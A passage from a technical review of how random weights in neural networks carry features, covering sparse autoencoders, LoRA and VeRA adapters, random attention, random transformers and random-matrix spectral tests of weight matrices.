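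The second explanation is that random layers create or strengthen sparse structure. To compare the two explanations, Heap and colleagues generated data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time, and passed it through a random network with one hidden layer and a ReLU. Autoencoders trained on the original data recovered the generating directions almost perfectly if the sparsity penalty was neither too small nor too large. The network's output had no known directions to compare with, so they measured how sparse a code could be for a given reconstruction error. The original data were much easier to code sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, but this gap nearly closed after the random network. Both word vectors and their matching noise became easier to code sparsely after passing through a random network.

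This experiment doesn't show that features can be recovered through random weights. Simulations by Isely and colleagues do show this, but only for a single matrix without a ReLU. Their check would also work after a ReLU, because it compares the codes with the original signal and doesn't need the true directions in the later layer. Heap and colleagues don't settle which explanation accounts for the transformer results.

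The control experiment also can't show whether the network creates sparse structure of its own. It uses fresh noise for every token, which cuts the connection between the text and the activations, so descriptions of the text must fail either way. The latents tied to single tokens more likely reflect sparsity already in the input, because a random embedding table still gives each token its own fixed vector, which makes token identity an extremely sparse feature.

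A feature found after a layer may not have been made by that layer. The "Stark" latent appeared at layer 20 of a model in which no layer had learned anything. It may not have passed through random weights either. Transformers add each layer's output to its input, and Heap and colleagues trained their autoencoders on this running sum, so a token's vector could have reached layer 20 by addition alone. In an artificial network, unlike a brain, researchers can test the route by multiplying each direction found before a matrix W by W and looking for the result among the directions found after it.

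### Autoencoders with random directions

Random weights in the autoencoder itself cause a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on activations of width 2,304 from the language model Gemma-2-2B. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values. Another let each direction move, but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. A third fixed the encoder at random values instead.

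| Autoencoder (about 160 active latents) | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 on concept detection. The editing test swaps latents to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same. Automated descriptions scored 0.88 for the decoder near its random start and 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder.

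Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the constrained versions as matching the trained one. The trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 tests of explained variance, 21 of 30 tests of concept detection and 20 of 30 tests of editing. The results still support the paper's narrower conclusion that a good score on these tests does not establish that the directions are the network's own features.

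The version with a cosine of 0.8 is also not fully random. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction. That is about 29 times the typical overlap between random vectors at this width, so such a decoder can point substantially towards a real feature. The versions with fully fixed weights are a cleaner test of random weights, and they lose much more reconstruction quality.

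Korznikov and colleagues also generated data from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. When all features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, the fourth design recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common features.

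This is a harder setting than the reference example. Even with the true directions, basis pursuit would need about 130 dimensions by the asymptotic formula used earlier. But the fourth design succeeded, so the directions could be learned from the data, and the other three failed for reasons specific to those designs. None of these autoencoders reconstructs its input exactly, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to them. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that autoencoders trained on identical data can learn different features.

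### Comparing two networks

Random projections also mislead researchers who compare whole networks. Two standard measures, representational similarity analysis and linear centered kernel alignment, ask whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. Liu and colleagues showed that if both networks hold the same uncorrelated features with equal variance, and the sample of inputs is large, both measures reduce to

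Σ G_ij G′_ij / √(Σ G_ij² · Σ G′_ij²)

where G = AᵀA lists the inner products between the first network's feature directions, and G′ does the same for the second. The feature values have dropped out of the formula.

Suppose that both sets of directions are random, independent and of length about 1. The m diagonal entries of G and G′ are all about 1, so they contribute m to the numerator. The other entries have random signs and cancel. In the denominator they don't cancel, because they are squared, and about m² of them contribute 1/d each. The similarity is therefore

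m / (m + m²/d) = d / (d + m)

which is close to d/m when there are many more features than dimensions. In the reference example it is 0.004 on a scale where identical geometry scores 1, although both networks hold exactly the same million features.

The measure can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Two networks of width 16,384 that share only half of their million features would score 0.008, twice the score of two networks of width 4,096 with identical features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations with about a thousand features. Real networks should score higher than the formula gives if a few features account for most of the variance, or if training leads both networks to similar directions.

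A random matrix inside one network has a much milder effect, because the directions before and after it are related. By the same formula, the activations before and after a square Gaussian matrix have a similarity of about 0.71, and those before and after a random rotation have a similarity of 1.

Comparing recovered features instead of raw activations should remove the problem. In simulations, Liu and colleagues trained autoencoders that had access to the true features, and the similarity returned to nearly 1 when the layer was wide enough for sparse recovery. Autoencoders trained only on the activations did almost as well. For the image models DINO and CLIP, latents from one model usually predicted the other's activations better than raw activations did. This is weaker evidence of shared features, because the two autoencoders were trained jointly to reconstruct each model's activations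 from the other's latents.

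## Networks trained around fixed random weights

The third step of the argument requires that training find readers for features behind a random matrix, not only that such readers exist. Researchers can test this by freezing some of a network's weights at their random starting values and training the rest.

A partly random network might score well because its trained weights are enough on their own. To control for this, Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018), in *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, trained only some of the filters in each layer of image classifiers and either froze the others at random values or set them to zero. They reported a gap between the two versions, but the zeroed networks also did well. A network with 60% of its filters set to zero nearly reached its usual 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a full training run. Part of the success of partly random networks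 therefore comes from spare capacity.

The role of the random weights also matters. A random matrix *transmits* if a trained matrix directly follows it and performs the rest of the computation. It *selects* if its outputs determine which information moves where, as in attention. It *computes* if a nonlinear function follows it and later layers depend on the resulting combinations. The channel described in the earlier sections only has to transmit.

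### Adapters with a random input matrix

The cleanest test of transmission comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a trained model. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, so that the layer outputs

W₀x + UPx

The down-projection P compresses the d activations to r numbers, often between 8 and 64, and the up-projection U expands them again. Papers on LoRA usually call the two matrices A and B. P starts at random values and U at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. If P stays frozen, U receives only a random projection of x and must be trained to use it.

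Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, worked out the best U for a simple linear model. Suppose that the adapter should add Δx to the output, that the activations have covariance Σ and that the rows of P are orthonormal. Then the best choice is

U = ΔΣPᵀ(PΣPᵀ)⁻¹

If the activations spread equally in all directions, the formula reduces to U = ΔPᵀ, whose rows are matched readers. Otherwise, it also corrects for directions that tend to be active together.

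If the activations were spread equally over all d dimensions, however, an adapter with a frozen random P could capture on average only a fraction r/d of the desired change, measured by squared size. That is under 1% for r = 8 and d = 1,024. Freezing a random U and training P would do equally well. A frozen P can work well only if the activations that matter occupy few dimensions. If they span at most r dimensions, Zhu and colleagues show that some U lets a random P reproduce any trained adapter exactly. Computing that U requires inverting a random r × r matrix, which magnifies noise, but typically only by a factor of about 4 at r = 8, compared with 95 for a random square matrix of width 4,096. Freezing U would still discard most of the output directions, so Zhu and colleagues expected a frozen P to do better than a frozen U.

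Their experiments mostly agree, though the differences are small. They fine-tuned the language model BART-large to summarize news articles and scored the summaries by word overlap with reference summaries. With r = 16, freezing P gave 42.9 and freezing U gave 42.4. Training both matrices with r = 8, which takes the same number of trained weights, gave 43.8. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on instructions and measured its accuracy on MMLU. It scored 43.1% before fine-tuning, 44.8% with an ordinary adapter of rank 32, and 46.5% with a frozen P of rank 64, which has the same number of trained weights as the ordinary adapter. Their result for a frozen P of rank 32 is unreliable, because the reported average is 45.4% but the plain average of the four category scores beside it is 43.0%.

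Zhu and colleagues also derived a smaller bound on the gap between training and test performance when only one matrix is trained. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) points out that this bound holds on average over many random draws, so it gives no guarantee for a particular P.

*VeRA* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2023) froze both matrices and used the same random pair in every layer. It trained only two lists of scaling factors for each adapted weight matrix, one for the r compressed numbers and one for the d outputs. Besides transmitting features, the random matrices limit the changes the adapter can make. The adapter can't learn a new reader direction for each output, so it has to build the desired change by adjusting the strengths of r fixed random pieces.

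Training only the scaling factors was enough for many tasks. On six language-understanding tasks, RoBERTa-large averaged 87.8 with VeRA's 61,000 trained scaling factors, the same as with an ordinary LoRA adapter of 800,000 weights. An adapter that froze only P averaged 87.7 with 3.7 million trained weights. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama, GPT-4 rated the answers 4.77 out of 10 with VeRA and 5.03 with LoRA, which trained a hundred times as many weights. On the smaller RoBERTa-base, VeRA averaged 85.2 and LoRA 86.6, but this comparison favors LoRA because its scores on three of the tasks came from models first trained on a larger related dataset.

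Kopiczko and colleagues also varied the distribution of the random entries. When they drew the entries between 0 and 0.1 instead of symmetrically around zero, accuracy on RTE, a task with two possible answers, fell from about 85% to 53%. With r = 256 and d = 1,024, such a matrix stretches the direction (1, 1, …, 1) about 18 times as much as any other, so its output carries little information about how inputs differ. This result is consistent with the distance lemma, which requires entries with mean zero. But the larger entries could also have caused part of the drop, since starting the scaling factors ten times larger reduced accuracy to 60%.

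### Attention with frozen queries and keys

In attention, three matrices turn each token's activations into a query, a key and a value vector. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first token receives. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trained everything else from scratch, including the value matrices, the embeddings and the feed-forward layers. In a more extreme version, called MixiT, they replaced the attention scores with a fixed random matrix that is the same for every input. They tuned the training settings separately for each version.

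| Task | Fully trained | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random scores (MixiT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text, log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Retrieving a value by its key | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeated look-up (k-hop) | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
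| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

Dong and colleagues call the version with frozen queries and keys competitive on language. They report the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If the logarithms are natural, the frozen version's perplexity was 12% higher than the trained model's on web text and 34% higher on Wikipedia, and MixiT's was more than twice the trained model's on both.

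The frozen version also learned *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In the retrieval task, the input is a list of up to 30 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the model has to produce the matching value. In the first layer of a two-layer model, each token attended to the one before it, so each value's activations included its key. In the second layer, the final token attended to the value with the matching key.

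The random matrices in this model mainly affect which positions attention copies from. The information used for matching passes through them, while the copied content passes through trained value matrices. Training can adapt on both sides of the random matrices, because earlier layers can learn to write features in directions that already give high attention scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show that only later parts of the network adapted to a random projection.

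Part of the success may have nothing to do with randomness. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, observe that attention depends on the activations only through their products with the three matrices, so a change of coordinates can turn any invertible query matrix into the identity. Their proof for many layers needs simplifying assumptions, but in experiments a GPT-style model of 117 million parameters, with the identity as its query matrix and an adjusted scaling factor, matched a standard one of 124 million. Fixing the query matrix therefore does little harm, even when the matrix isn't random. Karbevski and Mijoski still trained the key matrix, so their result explains only part of what Dong and colleagues found.

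Dong and colleagues prove that a single layer with frozen queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on earlier inputs, though the theorem sets no limit on the number of attention heads. They attribute MixiT's failures to its attention being linear in the input, so it can't represent an induction head. This argument covers only the attention step. The full model also has trained feed-forward layers, and it added ten-digit numbers perfectly, which requires nonlinear combinations of different tokens. A more specific explanation is that the relevant position in the retrieval task changes with every input, while the random scores stay the same. Extra heads gave the feed-forward layers more fixed mixtures to use and raised MixiT's accuracy on parentheses from 77.9% with 4 heads to 91.8% with 256.

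Another experiment froze the feed-forward layers instead and left attention trainable. These models solved the retrieval task perfectly but were poor at memorizing arbitrary associations. They stored 1.13 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.25 for models with frozen queries and keys and 2.98 for the fully trained model. Memorization suffered most when the feed-forward weights stayed random because those layers perform the main nonlinear computation on each token.

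### Training only the embeddings

Zhong and Andreas, in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze all the intermediate layers and trained only the embedding tables, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors, and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into predictions. One task was modular addition, in which the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 199. The models had two layers, and at width 1,024 the modular addition model had about 204,000 trained weights and 25 million frozen ones. The other tasks were versions of those above: retrieving a value by its key, adding ten-digit numbers and checking parentheses. The table gives the median accuracy over ten random starts.

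| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

Zhong and Andreas attribute the fully trained wide model's 92.3% on parentheses to imperfect training settings, so the random model's higher score there is little evidence that it is better at the task. The wide random models also solved the tasks in similar ways to trained ones. Their attention patterns in the retrieval task looked like induction heads, and their embeddings for modular addition arranged the numbers in circles.

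Zhong and Andreas then tested which trained part was responsible. Training only the unembedding most closely matches the third step of the argument, since it fits a linear reader to the output of random layers. This gave 0.4% accuracy on new modular additions, 17.7% on retrieval and 27.3% on ten-digit addition. Training only the embeddings gave 100% on every task except modular addition, where accuracy on new examples was 1.2%. Success in these models therefore depended mostly on choosing inputs that the random layers would process usefully. The random layers selected and computed features as well as transmitting them, and a trained unembedding could not supply a combination that those layers had not formed.

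Their limits were clearer when no simple algorithm could solve the task. In the memorization test, a two-layer model of width 128 had to learn a random value between 1 and 512 for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. Each value takes 9 bits to store.

| Model | Pairs memorized | Trained parameters | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 80.5% | 659,584 | 2.88 |
| Only embeddings and unembedding trained | 4.5% | 262,784 | 0.41 |

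The random model was at a disadvantage because it had fewer trained parameters and used each one about seven times less efficiently. Each number in a pair has its own embedding, but the answer depends on both numbers together, and only the random layers can combine them.

Language modeling also needs a lot of memorization. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for fully trained models. A fully trained model of width 32 did about as well, though it had only 0.7 million trained parameters and the random transformer had some 10 million. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic but made little sense.

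Zhong and Andreas measured how much of the variance in the activations lay along the ten strongest directions. In the random models of width 1,024, the share ranged from 21% to 86% depending on the task and layer, while ten arbitrary directions would account for about 1%. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only about 2–5%, so the models weren't relying on just a few neurons. Zhong and Andreas call this *subspace selection*, meaning that the embeddings steer the activations into a small subspace on which the random layers already do something close to the task. Fully trained models also used small subspaces on the algorithmic tasks, often smaller ones. In language modeling, however, the random models' activations were more concentrated, with about 32% of the variance in ten directions after the last layer, compared with 18% for the trained models.

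### Width and depth compared with the theory

In theory, a wide random matrix should transmit a small subspace almost perfectly. If the activations stay within s dimensions, a Gaussian matrix of width d stretches them by factors between about 1 − √(s/d) and 1 + √(s/d). For s = 10, the range is 0.90 to 1.10 at width 1,024 and 0.21 to 1.79 at width 16. Zhong and Andreas's results at the two widths are consistent with the theory, but poor transmission probably doesn't limit the larger random models.

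Another of their experiments suggests the same. They generated small random transformers with three layers and trained the embeddings of a larger random transformer to imitate their outputs. The larger models performed only as well as fully trained transformers that were shallower or much narrower, and their error rose sharply as the width of the target grew from 12 to 16 to 32. A random matrix of width 512 should transmit 32 dimensions almost as well as 12, since the range of its stretch factors widens only from 0.85–1.15 to 0.75–1.25.

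Computing with random weights is much more sensitive to the number of active features, k, than transmitting features through them. As shown earlier, the error in reading the AND of two features from a random ReLU layer of width d is about 2.8k/√d. With only those two features active, the error is 1.4 at width 16 and 0.18 at width 1,024, so only the wider layer gives a usable answer. Keeping the error fixed requires width to grow with the square of k, whereas transmission on typical inputs requires width to grow only in proportion to k. The formula is a rough guide because it assumes a ReLU and random feature directions, while Zhong and Andreas's models had attention, a different nonlinear function and trained embeddings. On TinyStories, their random model of width 512 performed about as well as a fully trained model of width 32. This is a large penalty, but the comparison can't by itself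 distinguish a square law from a constant factor.

For adapters, the relevant width is the rank r. Reading one of fifty equally strong, randomly directed features from 8 numbers with a matched reader would give an error of √(50/8) = 2.5, which is too large to be useful. Adapters therefore depend on tasks needing only a small part of what the activations contain. Doubling r should still help, because it makes the inverse that U has to learn less sensitive to noise. If the relevant activations span 8 dimensions, the typical noise magnification falls from about 4 at r = 8 to 1.5 at r = 16.

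Greater depth can also reduce accuracy. When Dong and colleagues trained only the embeddings and unembedding on ten-digit addition, accuracy was 100% with 2 layers but 23.5% with 8 and 22.9% with 16. They attribute this to *rank collapse*, in which the activations of different tokens grow more alike. In language models, the covariance between different tokens' final activations rose from 0.002 with 2 layers to 0.054 with 32. The theory predicts an effect in this direction, since each random ReLU layer reduces the angles between inputs. MixiT, whose random scores are scaled to prevent collapse, reached 100% on addition with 2, 8 and 16 layers. But MixiT also trains its feed-forward layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale.

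### When the random matrix is free to change

Because the random weights stayed fixed in all of the successful frozen models, their results show that training can adapt the rest of a network to random weights, but not that an ordinary trained network relies on what is left of its initialization. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training develops the mechanisms they found or entirely different ones. In the language experiments of Dong and colleagues, fully trained models had lower perplexity on both datasets than models with frozen queries and keys, which suggests that training benefits from changing those weights.

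Ordinary LoRA offers a partial test because it trains both P and U. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large several times and found that the learned U matrices were similar when the task was the same, even from different random starts. The learned P matrices were similar only when they started from the same random values, whatever the task. *IPA* (2025) reports the same pattern across 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language problems, with differences between tasks appearing almost entirely in U. It concludes that P acts mainly as a random projector.

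This is partly because the gradient for P is proportional to Uᵀ, and U starts at zero, so P doesn't change in the first step. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports that freezing P matches a standard approximation of training in which the network's response to updates stays constant, and that it does no harm and sometimes makes training more stable. But P doesn't need to be random. When Zhu and colleagues started P at zero and U at random values, then trained both, the average score on language-understanding tasks was 87.8, compared with 87.7 for the usual arrangement.

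LoRA is therefore a real case in which training leaves a random matrix mostly unchanged and learns to read from it. But the conditions are unusually favorable, because fine-tuning is short, the required change is small, and the model around the adapter already computes useful features. A language model trained from scratch has to create those features over a much longer run, in which all its weight matrices start out random and are trained together.

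## Why weights that look random can still matter

The frozen down-projection P of a LoRA adapter looks like noise on its own, yet the adapter can't work without it. Researchers usually test for randomness one weight matrix at a time, but whether a matrix carries features also depends on the components that write to it and read from it.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Take a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is at least m, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance σ²/n. If the matrix grows while the ratio q = m/n stays fixed, the distribution of its singular values approaches a fixed curve, given by the Marchenko–Pastur law. The curve is the same for normal numbers, coin flips and any other entries with finite variance. It lies between two edges,

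x_min = σ(1 − √q) and x_max = σ(1 + √q)

and its height at a singular value x between them is

√((x² − x_min²)(x_max² − x²)) / (πqσ²x)

For a square matrix with σ = 1, the height simplifies to √(4 − x²)/π. At width 4,096, about 2,500 singular values lie between 0 and 1, and about 1,600 lie between 1 and 2. Matrices that are far from square have no singular values near zero. For example, a 128 × 4,096 matrix whose entries have variance 1/128 has 128 singular values, all between about 4.7 and 6.7.

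Researchers have to estimate σ, which sets the edges of a trained matrix's bulk, before they can separate the outliers from the bulk. A finite random matrix can have singular values slightly past the edge. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* corrects for this, but at width 4,096 the correction moves the edge only from 2 to about 2.001.

A poor estimate of σ causes much larger errors. Dewage and colleagues estimate σ² as the median squared singular value divided by 1 plus the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square random matrix with σ = 1, this gives a σ² of about 0.33 instead of 1. With the usual formula for the edge, the threshold is then 1.14 instead of 2, and about 1,290 of 4,096 purely random singular values count as outliers. Dewage and colleagues report averages of 1,392 to 1,519 outliers per matrix in LLaMA-2-7B, so noise alone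 could account for most of these. They acknowledge that their estimate is approximate but describe the difference as slight.

Even with the correct edge, the bulk can contain learned structure. Suppose training adds one piece to a square random matrix with σ = 1, and this piece maps one input direction to one output direction with strength θ. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds* gives formulas for the result when the matrix is large.

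| Strength θ of the learned piece | Largest singular value | Squared cosine between learned and observed output direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 (edge of the bulk) | about 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

A learned piece adds an outlier singular value only if its strength θ is above σq^(1/4), which is 1 here. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the corresponding threshold for covariance matrices, the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, and treats the bulk as noise-like. But with θ = 0.9, the matrix still sends the learned input direction to the learned output direction with strength 0.9, while the random entries contribute only about 1/64 there. A later layer could easily read this feature, even though it can't be detected from the singular values.

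Researchers can also test the singular vectors. In a random matrix with m columns, the entries of a singular vector follow the Porter–Thomas distribution, a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√m. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, applied this test to a network they had trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. In the first hidden layer, the vectors for singular values above 2.3, about 14% of them, departed from the random pattern. The upper edge of the fitted Marchenko–Pastur curve was at about 2, so the two tests roughly agreed.

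This test also misses some learned directions. If a direction spreads evenly over many neurons, its entries can look normally distributed even if training produced it. The feature directions in the reference example are random unit vectors, so a matrix that had learned to read one of them could pass the test.

### Three examples

Let G be a random 128 × 4,096 matrix with entries of variance 1/128, followed by its transpose Gᵀ. Attention heads in models of width 4,096 commonly have this shape. Each matrix alone passes any test for randomness, but applying G and then Gᵀ returns every feature along its own direction.

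Suppose that only feature i is active, with value 1. The output is GᵀG a_i, and its component along a_i is

⟨a_i, GᵀG a_i⟩ = ‖G a_i‖² ≈ 1

The rest of the output is longer, with a length of about 5.7, but it spreads over the other 4,095 directions and contributes only about 0.09 to each. When several features are active, these stray components add up to the same interference a matched reader has at width 128, about 0.2 with 5 active features and 0.63 with 50. The features are therefore mostly readable after the two matrices when 5 are active, but not when 50 are.

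Arora, Liang and Ma (2015), in *Why are deep nets reversible*, used this effect to explain why researchers can approximately run trained networks backwards. A reading is a sum over the 128 intermediate numbers. Each number contributes a nonnegative term, the square of a weight times the feature's value, plus cross terms of random sign. The nonnegative terms add up, while the cross terms mostly cancel. In their theorem, a Gaussian matrix and a ReLU turn a sparse, nonnegative vector into activations, and random deletion then sets most of these to zero. The transposed matrix, followed by a ReLU with a negative constant, recovers the sparse vector with a relative squared error of order k/t, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of nonzero values and t is the expected number of activations that survive the deletion. Deleting another half of the activations at random and doubling the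 rest leaves the error at the same order, so no individual weight is essential.

Arora and colleagues assume that the weights of a trained network share the relevant bulk properties of random numbers, even if no one drew them at random. They call this the random-like nets hypothesis. The theorem also applies to untrained networks, so it shows only that random weights can carry sparse vectors.

Suppose we keep Gᵀ but replace G with H, an independent draw from the same distribution. No test on H alone could distinguish it from G. But the reading of feature i becomes ⟨G a_i, H a_i⟩, which has mean 0 and a typical size of 0.09, while the interference from the other features is as large as before, so the signal is lost. If we also replace Gᵀ with Hᵀ, the channel works again.

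A test that uses both matrices would detect the difference. The diagonal entries of GᵀG sum to about 4,096, the sum of the squared entries of G, but the diagonal entries of GᵀH sum to zero, give or take about 6. In a real network, the matrix that reads the features need not be the transpose of the one that writes them, so researchers would have to know what to compare.

Trained networks can also depend on the particular random values they started from. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image classifiers and then changed one layer at a time without further training. They either reset the layer to its own random starting values or filled it with new random values from the same distribution. In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units that classified handwritten digits, new random values in any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer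 to its starting values did almost no harm, except in the first layer, even though it erased everything that layer had learned.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which reset weight matrices in trained networks, are some of the best evidence that ordinary training can produce a network that relies on random weights. The effect was stronger in wider networks and weaker on CIFAR-10, a harder task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in wide networks most of the learning happens in the first layer, and the other layers act as random projections with nonlinearities. However, they reset whole matrices in networks with plenty of spare capacity, so the result is weak evidence about the bulk of a language model's weights after long training.

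Redrawing a layer's random weights does little harm if the next layer adapts to the new draw. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) explain why in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*. In a wide random layer, the inner product of the outputs for two inputs is an average over many independent neurons, so it is nearly the same for every draw. Two sets of outputs with the same inner products differ only by a rotation, and the next layer can cancel that rotation by rotating its own weights. They sampled new networks from the weight statistics of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and rotated each layer to fit the one before it. When the layers were wide enough, the new networks were about as accurate as the trained ones.

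Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix consists of 100 learned pieces, each of strength 10, plus noise with σ = 1. The learned pieces stand out clearly, with singular values around 10.1, and make up about 71% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. A researcher might reasonably keep these 100 pieces and discard the rest.

A feature whose direction is unrelated to the 100 learned input directions has on average 100/4,096, or about 2.4%, of its squared length along them. The reduced matrix discards the other 97.6%. It stretches what remains by a factor of 10, but this doesn't make the features easier to tell apart, because they all grow by the same factor. With 50 such features active, reading one of them from the 100 surviving directions gives an error of √(50/100) ≈ 0.71 for a true value of 1. In the full matrix, a readout matched to the noise has an error of about 0.23, including the disturbance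 from the learned pieces. The discarded part would be the better channel for these features, provided that something reads it.

### Why a network might not use the noise

**The network may not learn to read a random channel.** Training builds a reader for a feature only if the reader lowers the loss, and it can often build a dedicated route for the feature instead. A network can easily do this for an important feature, because learned changes can be effective even when they are tiny next to the random entries. A few thousand dedicated routes fit into such a matrix without much interference, but a million would produce the reading error of about 1.7 calculated earlier. So a random channel would matter mainly for the many features that are individually too rare or unimportant to get their own route, and the network loses little if it drops any one of those.

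Weight decay may shrink the random weights. Many training runs multiply every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that the gradient does not maintain falls to about 5% of its starting value after 100,000 steps. This is harmless if the next layer receives only the output of the random weights, because the signal and its interference shrink together. But a transformer adds a layer's output to its input, and in the reference example that input disturbs the matched reader by about 0.11. If the random weights have shrunk to 30% of their original size, the signal is 0.3 and still stands out. At 10%, the signal is 0.1, which is smaller than the disturbance.

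Training can gradually replace the original random values even if the bulk keeps its size. If the current noise has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise that the readers learned to match, the readers receive only half of the signal, so they have to keep adapting as the noise changes.

Important features may align with the learned directions. If the network strengthens the directions it needs, the third example describes only the features it doesn't need. The evidence for this is fairly strong in image classifiers. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2025), a network for handwritten digits kept its 98% accuracy when only the 60 largest singular values of a 784 × 1,000 layer remained. Guth and colleagues also found that they could project trained weights onto a few main directions without harming performance.

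Staats and colleagues compared the input directions of each weight matrix in language models with the directions along which the activations vary most. In the Bert up-projection they examined, overlaps exceeded 0.5 for singular values outside the random bulk, compared with a little over 0.1 expected by chance. Overlaps were considerably lower inside the bulk. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for LLaMA-2-7B in *SMoA*.

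But we should also expect a low overlap from a random channel, because its matrix isn't fitted to the data. The comparison can barely detect rare features either. In the reference example, one feature adds about 0.4% to the variance along its own direction, so no main direction of variation will point towards it. The overlaps show where learning has strengthened the most common patterns, but not how the rare ones pass through the matrix.

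**A skip connection may already carry the feature.** When a layer's output is combined with its unchanged input, the feature reaches later layers even if the layer's matrix destroys it. Residual networks use skip connections throughout. Zhang and colleagues found that many blocks in these networks tolerated having their weights replaced with their original starting values or with new random ones, presumably because the skip connection dominated.

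They also tested whether random blocks contribute anything. They trained networks with most residual blocks frozen at random values and compared them with networks without those blocks. The table shows error rates on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | All blocks trained | Most blocks frozen at random | Same blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 34.7% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
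| ResNet101 | 32.8% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
| ResNet152 | 31.7% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

The frozen blocks increased the error in the shallowest network and reduced it by more than five points in the other two. On CIFAR-10, they increased the error in ResNet50 and barely changed it in the deeper networks. So a skip connection can make random weights redundant, but it doesn't always.

The objection is weaker for attention. A skip connection passes on only what is already at a token's position, so a feature that moves from one token to another must go through the value and attention-output matrices. A random channel could therefore matter most there, although each head can carry only a few active features in its 128 numbers.

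### What happens when researchers remove singular values

Removal experiments set some singular values to zero and measure how much worse the network performs. Most of these experiments start with the smallest values, which is a weak test of a random channel. In a square random matrix, the smaller half of the singular values contributes only about 11% of the output's squared length for a typical input vector. Even if deleting the small values does no harm, a working random channel may still run through the rest of the bulk.

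Weights can pass a test for randomness and still hold learned information. In 2022, Staats and colleagues removed singular values from a convolutional layer in image classifiers, starting with the smallest. They could remove about 90% of them with little loss of accuracy. When a network had been trained on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorize, its accuracy on the training images dropped sharply once more than 30% were gone. They concluded that the network stored the memorized labels mostly in intermediate singular values, although the corresponding directions looked random. These weights differ from a random channel because training wrote the information into them.

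In language models, small singular values sometimes matter more than larger ones. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each matrix in a Pythia model into ten equal groups by size, then deleted one group at a time from all matrices of the same type. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage, but in the up- and down-projections of the feed-forward layers, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting a middle one.

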